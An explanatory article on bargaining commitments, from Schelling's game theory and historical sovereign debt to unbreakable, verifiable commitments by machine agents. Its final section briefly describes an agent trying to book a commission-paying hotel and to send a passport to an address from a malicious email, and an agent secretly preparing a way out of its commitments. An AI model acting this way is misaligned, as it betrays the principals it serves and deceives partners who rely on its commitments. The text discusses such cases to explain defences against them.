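# Unbreakable and verifiable commitments by machine agents, and their effect on negotiation

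## Commitment, threats and promises in bargaining

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own later choices, either to influence someone else or to hold itself to a plan. It is binding if the agent can no longer depart from its chosen policy, or can do so only with a stated penalty or probability. It is unbreakable, the limiting case, if no later choice by the agent, its successors or its owner can undo it. It is verifiable if a partner can check, before acting, what the policy is and that it binds. People and governments mostly rely on weaker commitments, such as signed contracts and staked reputations, which the other side may not believe. A machine agent that negotiates is a program, which an owner might lock and a partner might inspect, so its commitments could perhaps come much closer to being unbreakable and verifiable. Economists developed the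 theory of how such commitments affect bargaining in the 1950s and 1960s, with wage talks, house sales and nuclear deterrence in mind.

### Gaining by giving up options

Much of that theory goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His short memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, traces the idea to graduate school, before he spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations and repeatedly saw it in practice. He published it in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), the book that made it famous.

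The usual illustration is Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver gets 0 if both swerve, 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −10 for a crash. Chicken is a game in the technical sense, which means it has a list of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number for how much a player values the result. A player's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff given what the others do. The best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve (−1 beats −10), and the best response to a driver who swerves is to go straight (1 beats 0).

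A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Chicken has two in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a third in which each driver goes straight with probability one tenth. In the third, swerving and going straight both have an average payoff of −0.1, and the drivers crash in one meeting out of a hundred on average. The payoffs alone do not determine which of the three equilibria the drivers will play.

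In *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins describes a game of chicken in which one driver rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window as the cars approach each other. That driver can now only go straight, so the other must choose between swerving, with a payoff of −1, and crashing, with a payoff of −10. The other driver swerves, and the driver with fewer options wins. In Schelling's example, a driver speeds up until stopping is impossible, which works equally well provided the other driver realises it.

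Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg outcome, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. One player commits first, and the other sees the commitment and chooses its best response. The first player foresees that response and picks the commitment that leads to the best outcome for itself. Schelling does not use the name, but he treats the power to commit in such games as equivalent to having the first move.

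### What a promise can do that a first move cannot

Moving first is not always worth anything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players, here Ana and Ben, each either cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (Ana's first):

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is the best response to either choice, since it gives a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

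Suppose Ana can bind herself to a single action and Ben can see which one. He defects either way, so she gets 0 if she has committed to cooperate and 1 if she has committed to defect. The Stackelberg outcome is therefore no better than the outcome without commitment. To do better, Ana needs a conditional commitment, a policy whose action depends on what Ben does. She binds herself to cooperate if he cooperates and to defect if he defects, then lets him move first. Ben now gets 3 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, so he cooperates. Schelling works through a game with the same structure. If the players move in turn, it is enough that one of them can make a binding promise and let the other go first. If they move at the same time, both must be able to make one.

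Ana's policy combines a promise with a warning. Her undertaking to cooperate if Ben cooperates is a promise, because once he has cooperated she would do better to defect, for 5 instead of 3. Ben can rely on it only if it binds her. If Ben defects, she would defect anyway, so telling him this only informs him of incentives she already has, which Schelling suggests calling a "warning". A threat declares that in some contingency the threatener will do what it would plainly prefer not to do if the contingency arose. Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, because one would have every reason to call them, but telling the trespasser that one will shoot is a threat. Threats and promises fix a reaction to what the other party does, whereas an unconditional commitment, such as the missing steering wheel, fixes an action.

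Being unable to make a binding promise can be a serious handicap. A kidnapper may want to release a hostage, but the two may find no way to bind the hostage to silence. Schelling likewise counts the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation, because it lets the corporation borrow money or sign a contract with someone it might damage.

A threatener wants to be bound to carry out the threat but does not want to carry it out, before or after the event. If the threat succeeds, the threatener loses nothing. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in a standard textbook of the period, held that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the threatened party more than the threatener. Schelling disagrees. He argues that the threatened party compares its own payoffs from yielding and defying, so if it is sure of the response, the threatener's loss is irrelevant. For example, someone can threaten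 to smash a new car into another person's old one, even though the threatener would lose more. Schelling concedes that the threatener's loss starts to matter when players make mistakes or misjudge each other's payoffs, because a threatener who is truly bound may then have to carry out the threat.

A threat may also need a promise beside it. Schelling gives a game that comes to this, if Ben chooses first and Ana second:

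| | Ben goes left | Ben goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes up | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Ana goes down | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Without commitments, Ana would go up after left and down after right, so Ben goes left and gets 5, while she gets 2. If she only threatens to go down after left, he still goes left, because he expects 1 from going left and 0 from going right. If she also promises to go up after right, he expects 4 from going right, so he does, and each of them gets 4. For the same reason, police who want spies or conspirators to give themselves up have to offer immunity as well as threaten relentless pursuit.

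### Dividing 100 units

Ana and Ben now have 100 units to divide. Each files a demand in whole units. If the demands total 100 or less, each gets what he or she demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Every pair of demands totaling exactly 100 is a Nash equilibrium, whether 50 and 50 or 99 and 1. (Two demands for the full 100 are also an equilibrium, since neither side can get more than zero by changing only its own demand.) Schelling was interested in this indeterminacy. At any split, at least one party would have accepted less rather than have no deal, and the other party knows it.

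Ana opens by saying "I will take no less than 60." Suppose Ben then files a demand for 50, and Ana sees it before filing hers. She can file 60 and get nothing, or file 50 and get 50, so she files 50. Ben could have filed 99, and she would have taken the remaining 1. Her announcement gives him no reason to ask for less, because she would have made it whether or not she meant it, and once he has filed, keeping to it would mean losing whatever he has left her.

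Nash equilibrium places no condition on what Ana would do after a demand that Ben never files. The pair of strategies "Ana files 60 whatever happens, Ben files 40" is a Nash equilibrium because he can do no better than 40 given her plan, and she can do no better than 60 given his 40. Subgame perfection also requires the strategies to be best responses from every point that play could reach, including points that it does not reach. Filing 60 after Ben has filed 50 is not a best response, so the pair is not subgame perfect. In the subgame-perfect outcomes, Ben files 99 or 100 and Ana takes what is left.

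If both sides had to file their demands at the same moment, an announcement might have slightly more effect. If Ben believed her announcement, his best demand would be 40, which would make 60 her best demand. But he can announce 60 just as easily, and neither has grounds for believing the other, which fits Schelling's general point that "talk can be cheap when moves are not".

Now suppose Ana locks in a demand of 60 before Ben files, and Ben can see that she cannot change it. He gets whatever he demands up to 40 and nothing if he demands more, so he files 40. She announced the same figure earlier, but now she cannot lower it if Ben demands 50, and he has to take that into account. She could also lock in more than 60. In the Stackelberg outcome of this game, she locks in 99 and Ben settles for 1, at least if he maximises his payoff as the theory assumes. Schelling's essay, however, allows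 for a seller so enraged by the tactic that he refuses out of spite.

A commitment can be binding without being absolute if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Suppose Ana has posted a deposit of 30 units that she forfeits if she files less than 60. Ben files 69. She can hold out and get nothing, or take 31, lose 30 and keep 1, so she gives in. With a deposit of 60 or more, no concession leaves her better off than deadlock, and Ben files 40. Schelling makes similar calculations and notes that a penalty too small to change a player's choice is a loss the player would inflict on itself. The threshold can differ between players. In one of the book's games, one player needs a penalty of at least 3 to make a threat persuasive and the other needs at least 4, so if the only penalty available is between 3 and 4, only the first player can make a persuasive threat.

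### Binding, and being known to bind

Ana's lock worked because it held and because Ben knew, before he filed, that it held. Either condition can fail without the other.

Schelling's essay uses a house sale to show that a commitment can fail even when everyone can see it. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price is any higher. Paying $19,000 would now leave the buyer $4,000 worse off instead of $1,000 better off. The seller inspects the bet, sees that the buyer's incentives have changed, and appears to have lost. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The third party does best to accept, and the haggling starts again from where it was. The bet constrained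 the buyer's own later choices but did not stop the three of them from agreeing to cancel it. Schelling's remedy is to make the release expensive, for instance by betting with so many people that the seller cannot make a deal with all of them.

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) shows the opposite failure. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy all life if anyone attacks the country or tries to disarm the device. The commitment is almost unbreakable, but Western leaders have heard only rumours of a secret project in the Arctic, and they learn what it is when American bombers are already on their way. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, protests that a doomsday machine is pointless if it is kept secret, and the Soviet ambassador explains that it was going to be announced on Monday. Lindley (2009) takes the scene as a lesson that deterrence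 works through fear, so the adversary must know about the threat. Shmoop's *Dr. Strangelove Warfare Quotes* points out that such a system also doesn't account for a rogue officer who attacks anyway, a weakness that publicity might not have fixed.

The same thing can happen when Ana and Ben divide 100 units. If Ana locks in a demand for 60 and Ben does not know, he may well demand 50, expecting an even split. Their demands then total 110, and both get nothing. Without the lock, Ana could at least have matched his 50. An unseen commitment therefore doesn't help its owner and can hurt her, because it removes her flexibility without influencing the other side.

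A threat works only if its target knows about it, so the target can sometimes protect itself by being unreachable. A kidnapper who cannot reach the family cannot collect a ransom, and Schelling observes that someone who is visibly unavailable for messages may deter a threat. Being unreachable helps only before the threatener has committed itself. After that, it ensures that the threat goes unheeded and both sides suffer. The target can also commit first, or carry out the act before anyone has threatened to punish it.

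Scholars disagree about how well this theory describes actual bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* concedes that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using the tactic deliberately, intuitively or by accident. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) goes much further, arguing that Schelling's framework is confined by microeconomics and an American Cold War outlook, and that it misrepresents the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam that Schelling used to justify it. This is a serious objection to the theory as history, but it has less force against the theory as an account of what would happen if commitments were truly binding and the other side knew it.

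Schelling also considered that case, imagining a culture where the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely and everyone knows it. Haggling disappears there. If each side knows the other's limit, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, and the other side can only accept or refuse. (If they bargain by letter, two firm offers may cross in the post and leave both sides unable to back down.) Machine agents with unbreakable and verifiable commitments would be the nearest thing yet to that culture. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of binding themselves like this, and concluded that who can commit, and how, is mostly an empirical question about institutions.

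## How people and institutions bind themselves, and how well it holds

People and institutions already have several ways to make a promise or threat believable. These differ in what binds the party making the commitment, who can undo it, and how a partner can tell whether it will hold.

### Reputation

Reputation binds people because they lose something later if they break a promise now. Suppose a king owes his lenders 100 units. If he defaults, he keeps the 100 but can never borrow again, and being able to borrow is worth 20 units a year to him, starting next year. If he values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now, and discounts each later year at the same rate, the lost credit is worth 180 units now (20 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1), so he pays. If a war then threatens his throne and he comes to value a unit next year at only 0.5, the lost credit is worth only 20, so he defaults. He can end the commitment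 on his own at any time, and he is most likely to do so when he most needs the money.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use this argument to explain why reputation did not reliably hold rulers to their debts in early modern Europe, where wars were frequent and increasingly expensive. Rulers also turned on their lenders when a better source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants began operating there on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances.

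A reputation rests on past conduct, which may be a poor guide to how someone will behave when more is at stake. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post on how advanced AI systems might commit to one another, points out that if the stakes grow over time, most agents would choose to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. A reader replied in a comment that if honesty in small matters were such weak evidence, fewer agents would bother with it as a tactic, which would make it better evidence again.

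Threats also depend on reputation. The political scientist James Fearon observes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a government may fight a damaging war because backing down would lead other states to expect concessions from it. Some scholars explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A small nation may likewise fight a war it expects to lose, to show that it is hard to subjugate.

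### Contracts, collateral and delegates

A contract binds because a court can make whoever breaks it pay damages. The parties can cancel it together, as they could in Schelling's house sale, and either can usually break it alone and pay damages. The partner can read the contract and look up how courts have treated similar ones. But courts enforce only some promises, and only for parties the law recognises, which leaves out AI systems. They are even less help with threats. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if the ransom is not paid.

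Collateral can work without a court. The promiser hands over something valuable, and the partner keeps it if the promise is broken. Rulers used to hand over hostages, often their own relatives, as security for a treaty. The partner needs to check only that the pledge is worth enough and that the promiser cannot take it back. The English Crown's lenders could not rely on the second condition. The Crown pledged land in 1624 to extend an older loan and again in 1625 to borrow £60,000, but it kept control of the land and repaid neither loan until 1628.

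Another method is to hand the decision to someone with different incentives. Schelling gave the example of choosing a military commander whose motives the enemy knows. The economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd modeled a commercial version in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), in which the owners of competing firms choose how to pay their managers before the managers choose how much to produce.

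Suppose two firms each make a product at a cost of 40 per unit, and the market price is 100 minus their total output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns 400. If one owner pays the manager partly for sales, that manager will produce more at any given output of the rival. The rival sees the contract and cuts back. Under the contract that earns this owner the most, the firm makes 30 units and earns 450, while the rival makes 15 and earns 225. The owner gains the advantage of moving first, although both firms choose their output at the same time.

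The rival can hire a sales-minded manager too. When both owners choose their best contracts, each firm makes 24 units and earns 288, which is 112 less than if neither owner could commit. The result is different when firms with somewhat different products compete on price. Owners then do better to steer their managers away from chasing sales, and both firms earn more than they would without delegation.

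An owner who makes a commitment by delegating to a manager under a published pay contract can undo it by replacing the manager or rewriting the contract. A rival who suspects a secret revision has no reason to respond to the published version. Delegating to a software agent would raise the same problem.

### Time inconsistency

A government can fail to keep a promise even if it wants exactly what the public wants. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build. If the government could bind itself never to build dams there, people would live elsewhere. But once houses are standing, the best policy is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government puts up the dams. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan now but the planner will have reason to abandon it once others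 have acted on it.

Their main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expected when they agreed wages and prices:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u is unemployment, u* the natural rate, x inflation, xᵉ expected inflation and λ a positive constant. To see the problem in numbers, let the natural rate be 5 per cent and λ one half. Each point of unemployment has a social cost of 1, and inflation of x per cent has a social cost of x²/16. The total costs are then:

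| | Government delivers 0% inflation | Government delivers 4% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Public expects 0% | 5 | 4 |
| Public expects 4% | 7 | 6 |

The government's best choice is 4 per cent inflation, whatever the public expects. The public can work this out, so it expects 4 per cent and gets it, with a loss of 6. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have the same unemployment and a loss of only 5. A mere promise of zero would not help, because if people believed it, the government would do better to break it.

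Kydland and Prescott conclude that policymakers should follow rules instead of choosing the best action at each moment. They want the rules to be simple, so that everyone can see when policymakers break them. They suggest, for example, that the US Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. The delay would leave policymakers almost no room to exploit expectations people had already formed.

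Many governments have instead delegated the decision to an independent central bank, whose officials serve fixed terms and have instructions to keep inflation low. A statute binds the government, but the legislature that passed it can repeal it. Some of these statutes also contain an explicit way out, such as the Bank of England Act 1998, which lets the Treasury take over monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances. The public can read the law, but to judge how firmly it binds the government, they have to look at how governments have treated the bank and how much inflation the bank has allowed.

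### The English Crown and its lenders

A constitution is supposed to bind the state, which also enforces everyone else's promises. Kydland and Prescott note that even a ruling majority might want such limits. If workers controlled policy, for instance, they could gain from a constitution that stopped them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because capitalists would then save more and wages would rise. The best-known historical case is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II.

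The Stuart kings had been bad debtors. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the year's interest but refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624 without the lenders' consent, and repaid the principal only in 1628. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

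After 1688, as North and Weingast describe, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. The king could no longer dismiss judges at his pleasure. Parliament assigned the proceeds of new taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694, the subscribers to a large government loan founded the Bank of England, which handled the loan accounts and could not lend the Crown more without Parliament's permission. If the government stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop payments too, so a default on old loans would also have cut off new money. Parliament had also now helped to remove two kings, Charles I and James II, so later kings had to take the threat of removal seriously.

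Lenders would still have worried if Parliament had simply taken over the king's power to default. North and Weingast argue that it could not easily do so, because Crown, Parliament and courts could each block the others, and because the commercially minded Whigs who led Parliament did not want the state interfering with the courts.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688, or 2 to 3 per cent of national income, to £16.7 million in 1697, or about 40 per cent. The government paid 14 per cent on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, 6 to 8 per cent by the end of that decade, and 3 per cent in the 1730s. More borrowing at lower rates suggests that lenders had come to see the government as a safer debtor.

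Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, dispute the link between Britain's constitutional changes and cheaper borrowing. They find that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability, and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. They conclude that investors do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

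In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) defends a narrower version of the original claim. He argues that the Stuarts' main failing was that nobody could trust them to respect Parliament's rights, and that Parliament dealt with this by granting taxes for short periods. James II had received most of his revenue for life. William got the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for a year. By Cox's calculation, the revenue that Parliament could cut off, discounted for the delay, rose from about 7 per cent of the Crown's annual income to 69 per cent. Parliament became much more willing to vote taxes, and by 1700 receipts were three times their average for 1665 to 1685.

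These findings are compatible. The new rules changed the Crown's position relative to Parliament within a few years, while lenders took much longer to treat British debt as safe. Lenders could read the statutes in 1689 without yet knowing whether the arrangement would survive a major war or an attempt to restore the Stuarts.

### Promises between states

Political scientists have often said that states fight because there is no court above them. Fearon thinks this explanation is incomplete, because war is expensive and both sides should prefer a deal. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a territory worth 100 units, and a war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40. He asks what could stop rational governments from agreeing on one.

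One cause of war is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reason to exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence and a much-improved army, but the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply said so, and explaining its war plan would have helped them defeat it. A better means of commitment would not by itself remove this cause of war.

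His other main answer is that a government may be unable to bind itself to a deal that both sides prefer to war, particularly when power is shifting. Suppose a territory yields 100 units a year forever, and both states value a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now, so the territory is worth 1,000 units now. The declining state would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but from next year that probability falls to 0.3. The winner keeps the territory, and each side loses 100 units in the fighting.

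Fighting now is worth 600 to the declining state (0.7 × 1,000 − 100) and 200 to the rising one. Both would be better off with a permanent agreement that gave the declining state 70 units a year and the rising state 30, worth 700 and 300. But next year a war would be worth only 200 to the declining state, the equivalent of 20 units a year. The rising state could then demand 80 units a year, and the declining state would have to accept. The declining state therefore cannot rely on a promise of 70, because the rising state will have both a reason to break it and the power to do so.

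The rising state could try to compensate by giving up all 100 units this year. That would be worth 280 to the declining state (100 now, plus 0.9 × 200 for what follows), still far less than the 600 it expects from war, so it attacks. In Fearon's general version this happens if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the value now of a unit next period, and c is the declining state's cost of war, measured in periods of the territory's full yield. In the example, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01.

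The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept, even if it expects no later attack and neither state is mistaken about the other. A binding promise of 70 units a year would prevent the war. So would a binding threat by the declining state to fight next year if the rising state demanded more, as long as the rising state believed it.

Fearon sees this problem in 1914, when Austria and Germany feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. He doubts that this caused the war on its own. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Fearon also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but finds them a less convincing explanation for war. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are also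 commitment problems. Rivals for a throne could draw lots, for example, if the loser could be relied on to accept the result.

Treaties bind states only partly. States comply mainly because they fear retaliation and a damaged reputation, and they can usually leave, often under the treaty's own terms. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty the following June. Some arms treaties allow inspectors to count missiles, which verifies a state's present conduct, but inspectors cannot verify what a later government will decide.

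### Automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union went further towards removing the later choice of whether to retaliate. By most accounts, its Perimeter system, which became operational in the mid-1980s, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. Leaders would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a protected bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* states that such systems could presumably act on sensor input alone, but in most accounts of Perimeter the launch still depended on the crew.

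Soviet leaders could decide not to activate the system, and because they kept it secret, an adversary had little means of judging it. As a deterrent, it therefore had the same fault as the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. It may also have been meant to reassure the leaders themselves. If retaliation was certain anyway, they had less reason to launch at once on an ambiguous warning.

Such a system also needs a trigger that works in situations its designers did not foresee. According to the forum post, unusual weather has contributed to false alarms that nearly led to nuclear launches.

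### Economic models of commitments that may fail

Most real commitments fall between worthless and unbreakable. Economists have built several models of such commitments, and the models differ on whether stronger commitment helps. We can describe all of them with Ana and Ben, who again have 100 units to divide.

Abhinay Muthoo's *A Bargaining Model Based on the Commitment Tactic* (1996) assumes that retreat is possible but costly, and that both sides know the costs. Ana and Ben announce demands at the same time. If these total more than 100, they negotiate a compromise, and each pays a penalty that grows with the distance retreated. When the penalty is a fixed amount per unit, a for Ana and b for Ben, the equilibrium demands total exactly 100 and Ana gets

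100 × (1 + a) / (2 + a + b)

If she loses 2 for every unit she retreats and Ben loses 1, she gets 60 and he gets 40. A stronger commitment gives the person who has it a larger share and leaves the other a smaller one. Nobody retreats, and no deal fails.

In Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), deals do sometimes fail. Each side first decides whether to commit itself to a demand or stay flexible, and then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. Trying to commit can be worthwhile for Ana because Ben may find that he would lose little by backing down, and Ben has the same reason to try. Sometimes, however, both find that they would lose too much, and they end with nothing even though both knew at the start that a deal was possible. Both may then be worse off than if neither could have tried to commit, even though each may have acted sensibly.

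Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen strengthen this result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). In their model, an attempt to commit has a small cost and succeeds with probability q. A player whose attempt fails remains flexible. Suppose Ben tries to commit to taking all 100 units. If he succeeds, Ana gets nothing whatever she does. If he fails and she has committed to taking all 100, she gets everything. So she should try too, and Ben can reason the same way. As long as q is below 1 and the cost is small enough, repeatedly eliminating strategies that no rational player would use leaves only the outcome in which both try to commit to taking everything. Both attempts then succeed with probability q², in which case the negotiation breaks down.

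If each player's attempt to commit succeeds nine times in ten, talks collapse 81 per cent of the time, and each player expects only 9.5 units before costs (assuming they split evenly when both attempts fail). Greater reliability harms both players here. If attempts never fail, the model also allows outcomes in which one player commits to taking everything and the other gives way, which avoids a breakdown but leaves one player with all of the gain.

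*Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, models two players who have no commitment device, but each has a small chance of being a stubborn type who makes a fixed demand and never gives in. An ordinary player imitates the stubborn type, and each side waits for the other to concede while delay reduces the value of the deal. The longer one player holds out, the more likely it seems to the other that they really are stubborn.

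Suppose stubborn types demand 60 of the 100 units and both players are equally patient. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, an ordinary player expects a payoff of 40, and delay wastes about 20 units. If Ana's chance is 2 per cent and Ben's remains 1 per cent, Ben concedes at once half the time. Her stronger reputation raises her expected payoff to 50 and leaves his at 40, so less is wasted. But if both chances doubled, neither ordinary player would gain. Abreu and Gul also show that if stubborn types are very rare and make a wide variety of demands, delay almost disappears and the more patient side gets the larger share.

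### Limits of the existing means

None of these devices works for every policy someone might want to commit to. Reputation only covers conduct that outsiders can recognise, and collateral only covers losses up to its value. Automatic systems can carry out a simple threat, but *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* doubts that they could represent a complicated trade agreement. The post also expects peaceful commitments to be generally easier to verify than threats, because verification often needs the other party's help and the target of a threat has little reason to give it.

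People can also undo each of these commitments if they accept the consequences, which may be damages, lost credit or a political fight over repealing a statute. A partner who wants to know whether those consequences are enough to deter the other side has to estimate what the other side will want later. Documents and inspections only partly help with that estimate. The lenders of 1689 could examine every clause that bound the Crown, but they still had to guess from past conduct whether the people who could change those clauses would do so.

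## What would make a machine's policy unbreakable

The English Crown's lenders had to guess whether it would keep its promises, because somebody could always change the rules. A machine agent's partner would not have to guess if nobody could change the agent's policy once the agent had adopted it. How close a machine can come to this depends on exactly what is fixed and who else could interfere.

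### What "arbitrary" and "unbreakable" require

An agent capable of arbitrary commitment can bind itself to any policy it can write down, where a policy assigns an action to every situation the agent may meet. "Ana demands 60 of the 100 units" is incomplete because it does not specify what she does if Ben offers 55 and a favour next week, if 20 of the units turn out to be spoiled, or if Ben never replies. Someone has to decide such cases later, and nothing binds that decision. The usual fix is a default, such as refusing in every case the rule does not mention.

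The device that binds the agent must also be able to carry out the policy. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* calls this "general programmability", and contrasts it with commitments that circumstances happen to make easy, as when geography makes one military strategy credible but not another. Even a perfect device cannot pay out money it does not hold, or act on a condition it cannot observe or compute. In practice, an arbitrary commitment can be to any policy that the agent has the power to carry out and whose conditions the device can check.

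A policy is unbreakable if no later decision by anyone can undo it. The agent might change its mind. It might also leave its own program unchanged but let a copy or successor without the restriction act in its place. Its owner might retrain it or switch it off. A third party might cancel the arrangement, as the holder of the bet could in Schelling's house sale. If the restriction binds the agent but not its owner, the partner still depends on what the owner will want.

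No physical device meets this definition without qualification, because someone with enough resources and access can break almost anything. Anyone who calls a commitment unbreakable therefore has to say who cannot break it, what powers those people have, and what the claim assumes about the equipment.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) spells out such assumptions in unusual detail. In the system it describes, the agent runs inside an "Airlock", software that holds the money and documents at stake and is the agent's only channel to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the action goes ahead only if the proof passes.

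In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels that an agreed AI model has rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address in a malicious email. Both attempts fail because the agent cannot prove that they follow these rules, so the Airlock does not need to detect the self-interest or the trick.

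For an action i in a state s, the agent has to prove that

for every state s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′)

C stands for the terms of the contract, and D is a model of the tool that covers every state the action might lead to, including intermediate ones. The model must allow at least one such state, or the statement would be true of an action the model does not cover. The proof must hold for every s consistent with the contract and with what the agent can see. Suppose the agent has committed 1,100 euros and wants to pay another 850 through a service whose fees could reach 60. The total might be 2,010 euros, so no proof exists, even if the fee would probably have been smaller.

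Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold at every instant while the contract runs, even if the agent is malicious. They make four assumptions:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The models cover everything that the tools can actually do.
- The Airlock's own control program starts the contract in a state that satisfies the terms, and keeps to them between the agent's actions.
- The Airlock runs as specified.

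None of these assumptions is about the agent, so if they hold, the agent cannot break the commitment. But each is about something that other people could get wrong or tamper with. Even proof checkers have had faults. Using the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, Tristan Stérin found seven ways to make the proof assistant Rocq accept a proof of a false statement, and Rocq's developers then fixed them. He found none in the core of Lean, which Ciliberto and colleagues use.

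The Airlock also enforces limits more readily than actions. An agent that finds no proof does nothing, and nobody can make it look for a hotel. If the parties want something to happen regardless of what the agent does, they have to write it into the control program, as they do with the refund the family receives if the trip and visa are not settled within 30 days.

### Ways to bind a policy, and ways out

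*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) groups commitment devices under reputation, delegation to a trusted authority, contracts and hardware, and notes that each depends on some social infrastructure. A software agent has further options, because people or other machines can copy, freeze, retrain or replace it.

The owner can fix an agent's code by putting it in memory that nobody can rewrite and destroying the keys that would authorise an update. This fixes how the program responds to each input, but what it does may still depend on which input it gets. A three-line program can demand 60 whatever happens, but someone may still persuade a frozen language model to accept 50 with a message that nobody anticipated. The owner can also ignore the frozen program and negotiate through another one, unless the frozen program alone controls what is at stake. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar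 AI scenarios* adds that an agent could prepare a way out of its commitment by secretly changing something in its surroundings before it makes itself transparent.

**Assets under a smart contract.** A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. It can hold money and release it only as its code specifies. Ana's agent could use one to post the deposit from the earlier bargaining example, and would lose 60 units if it filed a demand below 60. No court would have to recognise the agent. A person who received the lost deposit might secretly agree to give it back, so it would be safer for the contract to destroy the money.

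A smart contract binds only the assets inside it, and some contracts include a key with which the developers can replace the code. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, describe other weaknesses that have appeared in practice or that they expect once AI agents use such contracts:

- Whoever orders the transactions on the ledger can see other people's commitments before they take effect, and can insert a profitable transaction just before or after them.
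- Agents can report false information to a contract, which then faithfully carries out the wrong action.
- An agent that wants to commit first can flood the network so that its rivals' commitments do not get through.

Many systems punish violations instead of preventing them. This works only while the penalty exceeds what the violator gains, and Sun and colleagues mention a case in which it did not, with a loss of $20 million.

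An agent can hand the task to a subagent or successor whose instructions the partner can read. *AGI and Lock-in*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that developers could test AI systems in many simulated situations, including high-stakes ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, and could perhaps read their thoughts directly. It argues that this is feasible but leaves open how likely it is.

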